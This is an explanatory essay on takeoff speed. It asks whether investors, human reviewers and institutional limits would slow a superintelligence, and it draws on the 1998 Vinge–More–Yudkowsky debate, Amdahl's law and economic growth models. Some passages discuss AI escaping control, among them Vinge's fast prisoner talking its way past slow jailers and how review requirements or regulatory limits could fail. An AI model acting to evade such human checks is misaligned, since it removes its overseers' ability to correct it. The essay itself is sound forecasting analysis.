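# Would a superintelligence be held back by investors and slow human helpers?

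## Fast takeoff and the objection from money and slow helpers

A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to superintelligence. Some forecasters expect a takeoff to last days or months, and others expect decades. They disagree partly about computers and algorithms, and partly about how much an AI would depend on people. To improve itself, or to change much outside its own computers, an AI would seem to need investors to pay for hardware, workers to carry out its plans and experts to check the results. These people work at human speed, so if an AI cannot do without them, a takeoff cannot be over in a few weeks, however clever the AI is.

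A step that limits the speed of a whole process in this way is a bottleneck. An institutional limit is a bottleneck that comes from how people finance, organise, check or permit work, rather than from physics or the difficulty of the problem. The philosopher Max More argued in 1998 that such limits would rule out a sudden transformation of the world. He was responding to another argument, which is explained first.

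### Why anyone expects a fast takeoff

The British mathematician I. J. Good made the case for a fast takeoff in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a still better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the twentieth century. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement.

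This argument is about design. Turning a better design into a working machine still takes chips, electricity and somebody to pay for both, and the objection applies at that stage.

*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quoted Good's passage and gave the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the name still in use, "the Singularity". Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described it as a point past which existing models of the future stop working, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected rapid change by analogy with the step from animals to people. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He argued that machines running such mental trials at far higher speeds would make an equally large break. He wondered what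 the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event.

He also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind run very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce the strong kind, since a thousand years of dog thoughts might never add up to one human insight. To show how hard a fast mind would be to confine, he imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could do a year of thinking in about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge expected it to talk its way out. But at that ratio slow helpers might also matter a great deal, because an assistant who needed a day to run an errand would keep such a mind waiting for about 2,700 of its own years.

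The usual scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It measures the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). A slow takeoff lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other writers use "fast takeoff" more loosely, for any takeoff too quick for human institutions to respond to, and their figures run up to about a year. The difference matters because an objection that rules out a takeoff of three days may still allow one of eight months.

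In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff speed by economic growth instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. Sarma and colleagues point out that the two measures can diverge, because AI might improve very quickly inside a laboratory while the economy outside hardly changed.

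### The 1998 exchange

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea critically examined. He explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about it rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen did, but none of those three. Vinge replied to each, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to transcend human limits through technology. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* later republished the exchange (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

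Hanson thought timing was the central issue. In *Singularity*, a message to the list, Hanson (1998) observed that most thoughtful people would accept almost any degree of change over a billion years, and that Vinge expected comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. He read Vinge's analogy as a claim that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors doing the thinking, and he raised two difficulties. First, progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster. Second, computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. The second difficulty is weaker than it looks, because researchers used those computers for calculations and still did the research themselves. The first is harder to answer. It suggests that something besides the speed of individual minds, perhaps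 their number or the way they work together, has driven progress so far.

More's commentary went further into the role of other people. He took it for granted that human-level AI would come at some point, but he doubted two assumptions he found in Vinge's scenario.

The first was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. More conceded that weak superhumanity would probably be easy, since it only requires running the program faster. But a very fast human-level mind would still have to wait for the results of experiments, would still need the cooperation of slower minds, and would still have a human-level imagination. More pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, and cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it, so he questioned why AIs at the same level would do better. A single AI might think faster than a single person,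 but a community of people can get much of the same benefit by dividing up a problem. He thought that great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades, or even centuries.

The second assumption was that, once superintelligence existed, everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More argued that a superintelligence would need "plenty of money and the cooperation of others", including people, corporations and other machines, to change the world drastically. It would speed up the existing economy a little, but mostly it would have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Like many economists, More assumed that these organisations would remain slow to change. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which a few superintelligences would make little difference to overall growth, though many of them, far ahead of people, would make more.

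More argued that physical change would take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) arrived before the superintelligence. He also allowed that purely intellectual advances might meet less resistance than physical and organisational ones. These concessions make his position more moderate than the slogan suggests. It is also harder to test, because he never said how much money a superintelligence would need or how long it would take to arrange the cooperation.

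Vinge's answers were brief. On the speed of the transition, he only referred More to the analogy with evolution that he had already given Bostrom, another commentator. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had argued that superhuman minds would still depend on everybody else for physical power, and Vinge replied that they "would soon have their own infrastructure". The computer scientist Anders Sandberg had listed economic returns among the brakes on growth, and Vinge told him that such arguments would have to consider "just who (or what) is getting the economic return". That remark suggests a substantive reply, that an AI which earned and spent its own income would not depend on the patience of human investors. Vinge did not develop it, and he warned that his conjectures, taken together, were not consistent. He thought the most likely barrier was software, rather than money or helpers,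 because software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware, so that each doubling of computer power would bring the same small gain.

### Yudkowsky's reply

The fullest answer to More's first doubt came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a programmer designing a self-improving AI and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) called More's doubt the best objection anyone had raised. He agreed that a self-improving AI would probably get stuck, but disagreed about where.

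Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that starts out well below human level and rewrites its own code. Its progress depends on its power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the computing hardware it runs on, and efficiency is how much intelligence its code gets out of that hardware. Intelligence lets the program improve its code, which raises efficiency, which raises intelligence again. Whether this loop dies out depends on *r*, the size of each gain in intelligence relative to the one before. If *r* stays at 0.5, the gains shrink towards nothing and add up to twice the first one. At 0.9 they still shrink, but add up to ten times the first. At 1 or more, nothing inside the loop stops it. Yudkowsky says an AI has "bottlenecked" if its gains shrink towards nothing, and has passed the "Transcend Point" if they sustain themselves.

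He expected the worst bottleneck to come early, when the program could improve its existing parts but did not understand its own architecture well enough to design new ones. EURISKO, an earlier program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, had stalled at about that point. He argued that an AI that got past it would not stop at human level, because a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy. It would be like a chess champion who could have a million moves checked automatically in a fraction of a second. It would also be a far better programmer than the people who built it. He therefore expected a stall somewhere below human level, followed by a sharp jump that would pass human level without slowing down.

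Yudkowsky acknowledged that people all have roughly the same intelligence, which might mark a ceiling for any mind, and he wrote at least twice that More could be right. But he argued that we can learn little from the human case, because people do not wire their own brains. Genes and early development do that, by a process much less intelligent than the person it produces. This also answers More's point about cognitive scientists, who can study the brain but cannot edit it, whereas a program that is good at programming can edit itself. The reply shows that human history is weak evidence for a ceiling. It does not show that *r* would exceed 1, and Yudkowsky, who subtitled the essay "A Series of Educated Guesses", did not claim that it did.

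The essay doesn't directly address investors or human assistants, but its model has consequences for both. In the short run the seed AI's hardware is fixed and the jump comes from better code, so during the jump the AI doesn't need to buy anything or wait for anyone. If the jump carried it far enough, it could then build what Yudkowsky called rapid infrastructure, technology not limited by the pace of human industry. This is a coherent answer to More's second doubt, but it depends on the hardware being sufficient at the start. Yudkowsky conceded that it might not be, and that an AI with too little power could stay at human level for years, through two or three more doublings of computer power. He put the upper limit at ten years. During that time people would have to make and pay for better chips, so even in Yudkowsky's model the AI could depend for a while on the investors and human helpers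 More had in mind.

The mailing-list discussion did not settle this. On 11 September Yudkowsky listed six factual matters on which the whole debate depended, from the progress of computing to the behaviour of seed AIs. He put the course of human society last, as something that people could "factor in" if they thought it would disrupt the technology, whereas More thought the course of society would largely determine the outcome.

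### Slower AI and slower effects

In his commentary, More conflates two claims that later writers distinguish. The first is that human institutions would slow the growth of AI capability, and his example is a fast mind that has to wait for experiments and slower colleagues. The second is that these institutions would slow the effects of that capability on the world, and his example is a superintelligence that works at the pace of corporations.

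Sarma and colleagues divide the same process into three stages. First, an AI with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that made it. Then people put it to use in products and workplaces. Finally, its effects show up in productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment before 2045 may therefore both be right. Fast progress with slow adoption is possible, and some people find it especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what was happening inside the laboratories.

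Evidence for one claim is therefore often not evidence for the other. A medicines regulator that takes years to approve a drug delays the benefits of an AI that designs drugs, but does not slow an AI that is rewriting its own training code. A shortage of chips can slow both. A finding that companies adopt new software slowly is evidence against a world transformed in weeks, but does not show whether an AI could become superintelligent in that time. Rapid progress in a laboratory also does not show that hospitals and building sites will change as quickly.

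A company that pays for its next model out of sales needs customers, so slow adoption can leave it short of money for research. If investors pay up front, research can advance faster than adoption for as long as they are willing to wait. But More mentioned money only as something a superintelligence would need to change the world. Money could matter just as much earlier, in determining whether anyone can afford to build one.

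### Forced limits and chosen limits

The phrase "held back by people" also covers two kinds of limit. Some delays can't be removed by anyone's decision. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and chemical reactions take time, although a clever researcher may find a way to need fewer of them. Other delays last only because people keep them in place. A laboratory may require its staff to review every new model before training the next, a government may insist on licences, and investors may refuse to pay until they understand what they are buying. People who refuse can change their minds, or give way to an offer or a threat from a competitor, even if their refusal feels as fixed as a law of nature to whoever faces it.

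Both Vinge and Yudkowsky expected deliberate limits to fail. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a strong economic and military advantage that a law against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought governments would press on even if they were in deadly fear of the outcome. Yudkowsky expected cheaters to break an arrangement to raise everyone's intelligence in step. He also considered a "Pause", in which whoever first mastered nanotechnology confiscated everyone else's advanced technology and called a halt for a thousand years. He rated it "very slightly plausible".

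Their argument is strong where rivals are close together and cannot watch each other. It is weaker where one group has a long lead, or where a few suppliers control something everybody needs, because a limit can then hold without universal goodwill. It also depends on incentives, which people can change, so it cannot show that a chosen limit is bound to fail in the way that a signal is bound to take time to cross an ocean.

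The claim that a superintelligence would have to wait for human approval may mean that it could not proceed without approval, or that people would keep requiring it. The second is a prediction about politics and competition, and those who make it may also be expressing a wish. Vinge expected the transition to be extremely fast, but in his reply to More he wrote that a slow one "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

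## How far one slow step can hold back a faster process

More expected a superintelligence to work at roughly the pace of the people and organisations around it. How much they would slow it depends on how much of the work they still do, and on whether the AI can reduce its need for their help. Two formulas, one from computer engineering and one from economics, can be used to estimate the slowdown.

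### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. People spend 5 days deciding what to try and checking the results, and an AI does the rest of the work in 95 days. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, its part takes just under one day. The people still need their 5 days, so the whole project takes 5.95 days, which is about 17 times faster than before. An infinitely fast AI would bring it down to 5 days, or 20 times faster.

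The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about computers with many processors. To get the general rule, let the original job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of it that becomes faster by a factor *s*. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new time:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*). Near that cap, a faster AI adds little to the overall speed-up. Making the AI in the example 1,000 times faster instead of 100 raises the speed-up only from 17 to just under 20. Cutting the human share helps much more. If human work takes 1 day in 100, the hundredfold AI makes the project about 50 times faster, and the cap is 100.

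The law describes a chain of work in which each step can start only when the previous one is finished. A laboratory with many independent projects could hire more reviewers and finish more projects a year, though no single project would finish sooner. Successive generations of AI are much more like a chain, because each one helps build the next.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the law to argue against a fast takeoff in his Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026). A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could think up 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert concludes that the final bottleneck will be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time experiments take. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents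 Create Superintelligence?* (2026), also doubts that large numbers of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains. An AI that could choose its own tasks would escape part of Lambert's argument. He expects the AIs to run into the same trouble, partly because copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, but the problem would then be duplicated effort rather than slow people.

The human share may also shrink. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as many tasks, some of which only people can do. The model uses the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling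 automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs a person. A human share of 5 per cent would fall to 2 per cent after one doubling and 0.8 per cent after two, and Amdahl's cap on the speedup would rise from 20 to 50 to 125 in under nine months.

That calculation covers only the tasks an AI cannot do. When people choose to keep a task that an AI could do, such as a compulsory review, the company or the law determines how much of the work they keep, however capable the AI becomes.

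### When one input can partly replace another

Amdahl's law treats the slow step as something nobody can do without. In practice people often work around a shortage. A laboratory with too little computing power can think harder about which experiments to run, and one with too few researchers can run more experiments and think less about each. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and economists often put it into a "constant-elasticity" production function. With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is:

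*Y* = [½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the pace of AI progress, *L* is the amount of AI labour, and *K* is whatever stays scarce, such as human time or computing power for experiments. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily *L* can replace *K*, and the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

If both inputs equal 1 today, *Y* also equals 1. If AI labour then grows without limit while *K* stays fixed and ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, an elasticity of about 0.7, the cap is 2^2.5, or about 5.7 times today's pace. At ρ = −0.2, it is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes √(*KL*), which has no cap, although a hundred times the AI labour gives only ten times the pace.

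| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the AI labour | Pace with a million times | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

The bottom three rows are fairly close together with a hundred times the labour but far apart with a million times, and the caps differ even more. A forecaster who wants to know how far the process could go therefore has to distinguish an elasticity of 0.83 from one of 0.91.

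The same number matters when the scarce input is people. In Tadepalli's model, researchers move to the remaining human tasks as AI takes over the others, and the cap is the human-only share raised to the power −1/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity between tasks. If σ is zero, extra work on the automated tasks cannot make up at all for a shortage of work on the human ones. This is Amdahl's law, and a human share of 5 per cent gives a cap of 20. With the same share, the cap is 400 if σ is 0.5 and about 2,200 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. Tadepalli took that value from a model of automation across the whole economy, so it isn't a measurement of AI research.

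### Estimates for AI research

Sceptics of a fast takeoff have often relied on elasticities estimated in other industries. The research institute Epoch AI pointed to a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. On that basis, Epoch argued that AI progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow to a halt before efficiency had improved tenfold. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a later range of 0.5 to 0.7 from the same economists, but warns that the range applies to traditional capital, not AI.

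Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the cap should be higher in AI research. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls the piece a rough note. It reports that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps between about 2 and 100. But economists typically make these estimates where the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, and an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. The estimates also describe what happens when a firm gets more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as the company's best instead of its median. The median guess was six times.

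Forethought also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that computing power matters only because it is needed to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. One objection is that researchers learn much only from experiments close in size to the largest models, and that efficiency does not increase the number of those they can run. Forethought has a good reply, which is that algorithms kept improving over the previous decade even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size.

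Forethought also argues, less convincingly, that a cap below 10 is implausible, because unlimited researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing experiments early and optimise every part of the system. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller test. The argument is a judgement informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept the low cap. It thinks a ρ between −0.2 and 0 is most likely, which would mean that computing power holds back an explosion only in its late stages. Even so, it gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were more chips, could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

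Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They gathered figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 data points, each covering one company in one year. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from the size of that response.

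Their basic version estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power at 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other and there is no cap on what adding researchers can achieve. They then accounted for the growth of the models by replacing computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

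The two versions use the same spending data but differ in whether they treat the companies as buying computing power or near-frontier experiments. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies shifted their spending towards it, which looks like they were substituting it for researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that a single near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. If those experiments are the relevant input, the companies spent a growing share of their money on it even as its relative price rose, as they would if researchers could not replace it. The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which the spending data alone cannot show.

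The data are also thin. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this practically assumes a constant number of frontier experiments, and that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. The equal-weights formula then gives a cap of roughly 300. An estimate one standard error lower gives a cap of about 14, and an estimate one standard error higher gives a cap too large to matter in practice.

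Both of them later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings inconclusive. The paper cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the one-third assumption. It suggests that companies could give randomly chosen teams more staff or more computing power and compare their progress. Since that would be expensive, companies could instead ask managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

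### Why a cap may not prevent a fast takeoff

People can raise the cap by shrinking the slow step. In the 100-day project, the reviewers could check a sample of the results, or let another AI do the first check and look only at what it flags. If that cuts their work from 5 days to 1, the cap rises from 20 to 100. Doing the review while the experiments run saves little once the AI's part takes under a day, because that leaves less than a day of overlap. So the savings have to come from less human checking, which means either accepting a greater risk of missing a mistake or trusting the AI that does the checking instead.

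Substitution also tends to get easier with time. Forethought cites a suggestion by the economist Charles Jones that firms are stuck with their existing methods in the short run but later invent new ones that suit the inputs they have. Long-run growth fits a ρ of about 0 reasonably well. Forethought adds that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research within days or weeks, where a human industry would take years. This assumes that the reorganisation requires only thought. If it also requires new equipment or the agreement of managers, the less favourable short-run figure could apply for most of a fast takeoff.

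A capped process can still be very fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-only progress every year. With the speed-up capped at 20-fold, that much progress would take six months, and at 5.7-fold about 21 months. For comparison, in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much over the past year as they would previously have risen in two.

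Whether a given cap rules out a fast takeoff therefore depends on how many years of research, at the human pace, separate human-level AI from superintelligence. With a cap of 20, ten years of research would take at least six months, and a century of research would take at least five years. The existence of a bottleneck is not enough to show that a takeoff would be slow, and nobody has a good estimate of how many years of research are needed.

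### Diminishing returns and ceilings

Progress might also slow because the problem gets harder, and this would happen even in a laboratory with no people in it. Economists often describe it with this equation:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(1−β)

*A* is the level of the technology, *R* is research effort, and δ sets the overall pace. A λ below 1 means researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A β above 0 means ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. For example, AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and after that they have to look for another improvement. A company that dismissed all its reviewers would lift an institutional limit but would not make the next idea easier to find.

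Self-improvement keeps accelerating only if each round of research yields enough to more than offset the greater difficulty of the next. Tadepalli measures this by how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The central estimate is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and the plausible range is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, and an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. The only obstacle was too little gain in efficiency in 37 per cent and a shortage of human labour for the remaining tasks in 7 per cent. Both were obstacles in another 7 per cent. On these figures, a shortage of human labour is a much less likely obstacle than too little gain in efficiency. But the model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, and Tadepalli cautions that the 49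 per cent is not the probability of an explosion.

Naam's main argument against a fast takeoff, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), is that AI progress needs exponentially more resources just to keep up its pace. He argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he would expect it to fall short even if AI did all the research without human help. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of most technologies, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

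In a chart of the loop's strength, Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate a much smaller shortfall. Using Epoch's index of AI capabilities, they calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. It would need to be about 1.7 times as large, and they think it has been growing. In a note on their paper for METR (2026), two of them considered possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and computing power. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

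Unlike a slow step, a ceiling limits how capable an AI can become, not how quickly it gets there. Ord lists several possible ceilings. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Silicon chips and neural networks may have limits well below what physics allows, and good training data may not exist for some skills. Any of these could stop an intelligence explosion early, but an AI could still reach a low ceiling in a week.

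Ord also describes a limit on speed that slow people could impose, a minimum on the "generation time" that each round of self-improvement takes. Generation time ranges from seconds, for an AI rewriting the software that surrounds it, to months for a better way of training models and decades for a new way of printing chips. If it cannot fall below some minimum, capability cannot reach infinity on a particular date, as it does in some models, but it can still grow exponentially or faster. A law requiring a three-month review of every new model would set such a minimum. If each generation were twice as capable as the one before, capability could still grow sixteenfold in a year under that law. Faster growth would require larger improvements per generation.

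## Why a superintelligence might have to wait for investors

Every round of self-improvement uses electricity and chips, and until an AI has an income, somebody else has to pay for them. More wrote that a superintelligence would need plenty of money, but did not say how much or what would persuade people to provide it. Hanson addressed both questions, in 1998 with a model of the world economy and in 2008 with a thought experiment about a single firm looking for an investor. In 2009 the AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall asked how far an AI could get on its own earnings.

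### The return that savers would want

In the late 1990s consumption per head was doubling about every 35 years and computing power about every two. Some enthusiasts expected the economy to catch up with the computers, and Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, worked out what that would take. The model rests on three equations:

*r* = *p* + *a* × *g*

*r* = *i* × *A*

*g* + *n* = *s* × *A*

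The return savers require (*r*) depends on their impatience (*p*), the growth of consumption per head (*g*), and how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer (*a*). Hanson set *p* at 3 per cent a year. He set *a* at 1, which means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody twice as rich. People who expect to be twice as rich next year will therefore want two dollars then for each dollar they give up now, plus a little for the wait.

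In the second equation, *A* is the total return on the worst project that investors still fund, and *i* is the share of that return they keep. The rest goes to other people, such as competitors who copy an invention. Hanson put *i* at 50 per cent and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. The last equation is bookkeeping, where *n* is the population growth rate, which was 1.4 per cent a year at the time, and *s* is the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital instead of things to consume. Capital here includes people's skills, so *s* is not the household saving rate in official statistics.

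For 1995 Hanson took *g* as 2 per cent. Savers then wanted a return of 3 + 2 = 5 per cent, the worst project that got funded had to return 10 per cent in total, and the saved share was 3.4/10, or 34 per cent. If consumption per head doubled every year, *g* would be about 69 per cent, compounded continuously. Savers would then want 72 per cent, the worst project that got funded would have to return 144 per cent, and the saved share would be 70.4/144, or about 49 per cent. The top row of the table is Hanson's estimate for 1995, and the other rows follow from the same equations.

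| Consumption per head doubles every | Growth (*g*) | Return savers want (*r*) | Total return on the worst funded project (*A*) | Saved share (*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 10 years | 7% | 10% | 20% | 42% |
| 4 years | 17% | 20% | 41% | 46% |
| 1 year | 69% | 72% | 144% | 49% |
| 1 month | 832% | 835% | 1,670% | 49.9% |

The required return rises without limit, while the saved share approaches 50 per cent but never reaches it. So in this model, saving enough is not the obstacle. People would have to save somewhat more than they did in 1995, but nowhere near fourteen times more. That result depends on the arbitrary value of *i*. If investors kept 90 per cent of the return, the saved share would have to rise from 61 to 88 per cent, which is much harder to ask of people. And if investors gained more than the whole return, by making other people worse off,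 very fast growth would require a saved share above 100 per cent.

The hard part is finding enough good projects. Investors fund the best ones first, and the last project they fund sets the return that savers can get. Suppose a new technology offers a return of 144 per cent in drug design but doesn't improve returns anywhere else. Investors will fund every promising drug, but the rest of their money will still go into projects that return 10 per cent, so the world's growth rate will hardly change.

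Hanson also explained why a few spectacular projects would not raise the average. Hardly anyone owns a long-term right to try a particular idea, so rivals start on it as soon as it promises an ordinary return and lose the extra profit they could have made by waiting. Microsoft's hold on PC operating systems let it make many lucrative investments, but its competitors had fought hard for that position because they could foresee its value.

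A technology that brought about explosive growth would therefore have to improve almost every kind of capital at once. Free electricity, to use Hanson's example, would not do this. Consumers pay mostly for electricity's transport, so generating it for nearly nothing would make only a small difference, at least at first. Hanson found no technology that had met the condition. If the rise in saving since 1750 continues, all technologies together might meet it by about 2150.

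Human-level AI is an obvious candidate, because labour goes into nearly everything. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of AI that can do essentially all work. It finds that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then make more machines. This is the kind of argument Hanson had asked for, in standard economic terms. But it meets the condition by assuming full automation, which investors would first have to pay for. A few steps that still needed people or permits would hold back the rest.

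A more basic reply is that the model is about a different question. When Hanson pressed the Extropians list for a defence of explosive growth, Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't "know or care about" rapid growth of the world economy. He was predicting that somebody would create a superintelligence. One firm can grow very fast while the world economy does not. If an AI firm earned one hundred-thousandth of the world's income, its income could double ten times and still be only about 1 per cent of the total. Seven more doublings would make it bigger than today's world economy, so the world economy would eventually have to grow fast too, but a takeoff might not need those seven.

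The model is encouraging for such a firm. While everyone else's income grows slowly, savers want a return of only 5 per cent, so a company that can credibly offer 50 should easily outbid other borrowers. Savers would want 72 per cent only if they expected their own consumption to double within a year. Raising money would then become expensive just as people came to believe in the explosion, but a firm that had raised enough beforehand would not have to pay the higher rate.

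I think the racing argument is the part of Hanson's paper most relevant to takeoff speed, though it implies that overeager investors, rather than a shortage of money, could make takeoff gradual. If investors can foresee the payoff, they will start paying for AI research while it is still barely worthwhile, and much of the progress will come early.

### An AI that lives on its own profits

A firm that cannot or will not raise outside money has to grow on what it earns. Its growth rate depends on its reinvestment rate, which is the share of income it spends on improving itself, and how much that improvement yields. Yudkowsky gives a simple example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects a blog debate from late 2008. Someone's $100,000 of bonds at 5 per cent will grow by 4 per cent a year if they reinvest 80 per cent of the interest, and won't grow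 if they spend it all.

Hall applied this kind of reasoning to a self-improving AI in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*. The AI would have to pay for power, space, communications and equipment like any other business, so it could reinvest at most its profit margin, which Hall guessed was 10 per cent. To double its income every year at that rate, the AI would need about seven dollars of extra yearly income from each dollar it reinvested.

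Hall expected self-improvement to yield far less. He estimated that about 30,000 people were working on AI and assumed that together they improved it as fast as chips were improving, about 60 per cent a year by his figures. Each person therefore contributed about 0.002 per cent. A single human-level AI would contribute about the same, so it would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. By the time it had grown large enough to make its own chips, Intel would have improved too, and buying them would still be the better deal.

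This conclusion doesn't depend much on the 10 per cent. Hall got the same answer with an AI that reinvests everything and a research community a hundredth of the size. The AI would then improve itself by 0.2 per cent a year, still far behind the market. The argument does depend on the AI working alone and being no better at research than one person. Yudkowsky's seed AI is supposed to be much better, and Hall replied that such scenarios are circular because they assume superhuman ability at the start. That is a fair complaint about a jump from human level, but it has less force against an AI that is only human-level and exists in thousands of copies.

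Hall also considered a case in which 30,000 researchers give up their jobs to 30,000 AIs and spend their old salaries on renting servers. Better chips and software would more than triple the AIs' combined output every year, and after a decade they would be doing the work of about 5 billion people. Hall called this an upper bound. But the profit margin no longer limits growth in this case, because the money comes from whoever was paying the researchers.

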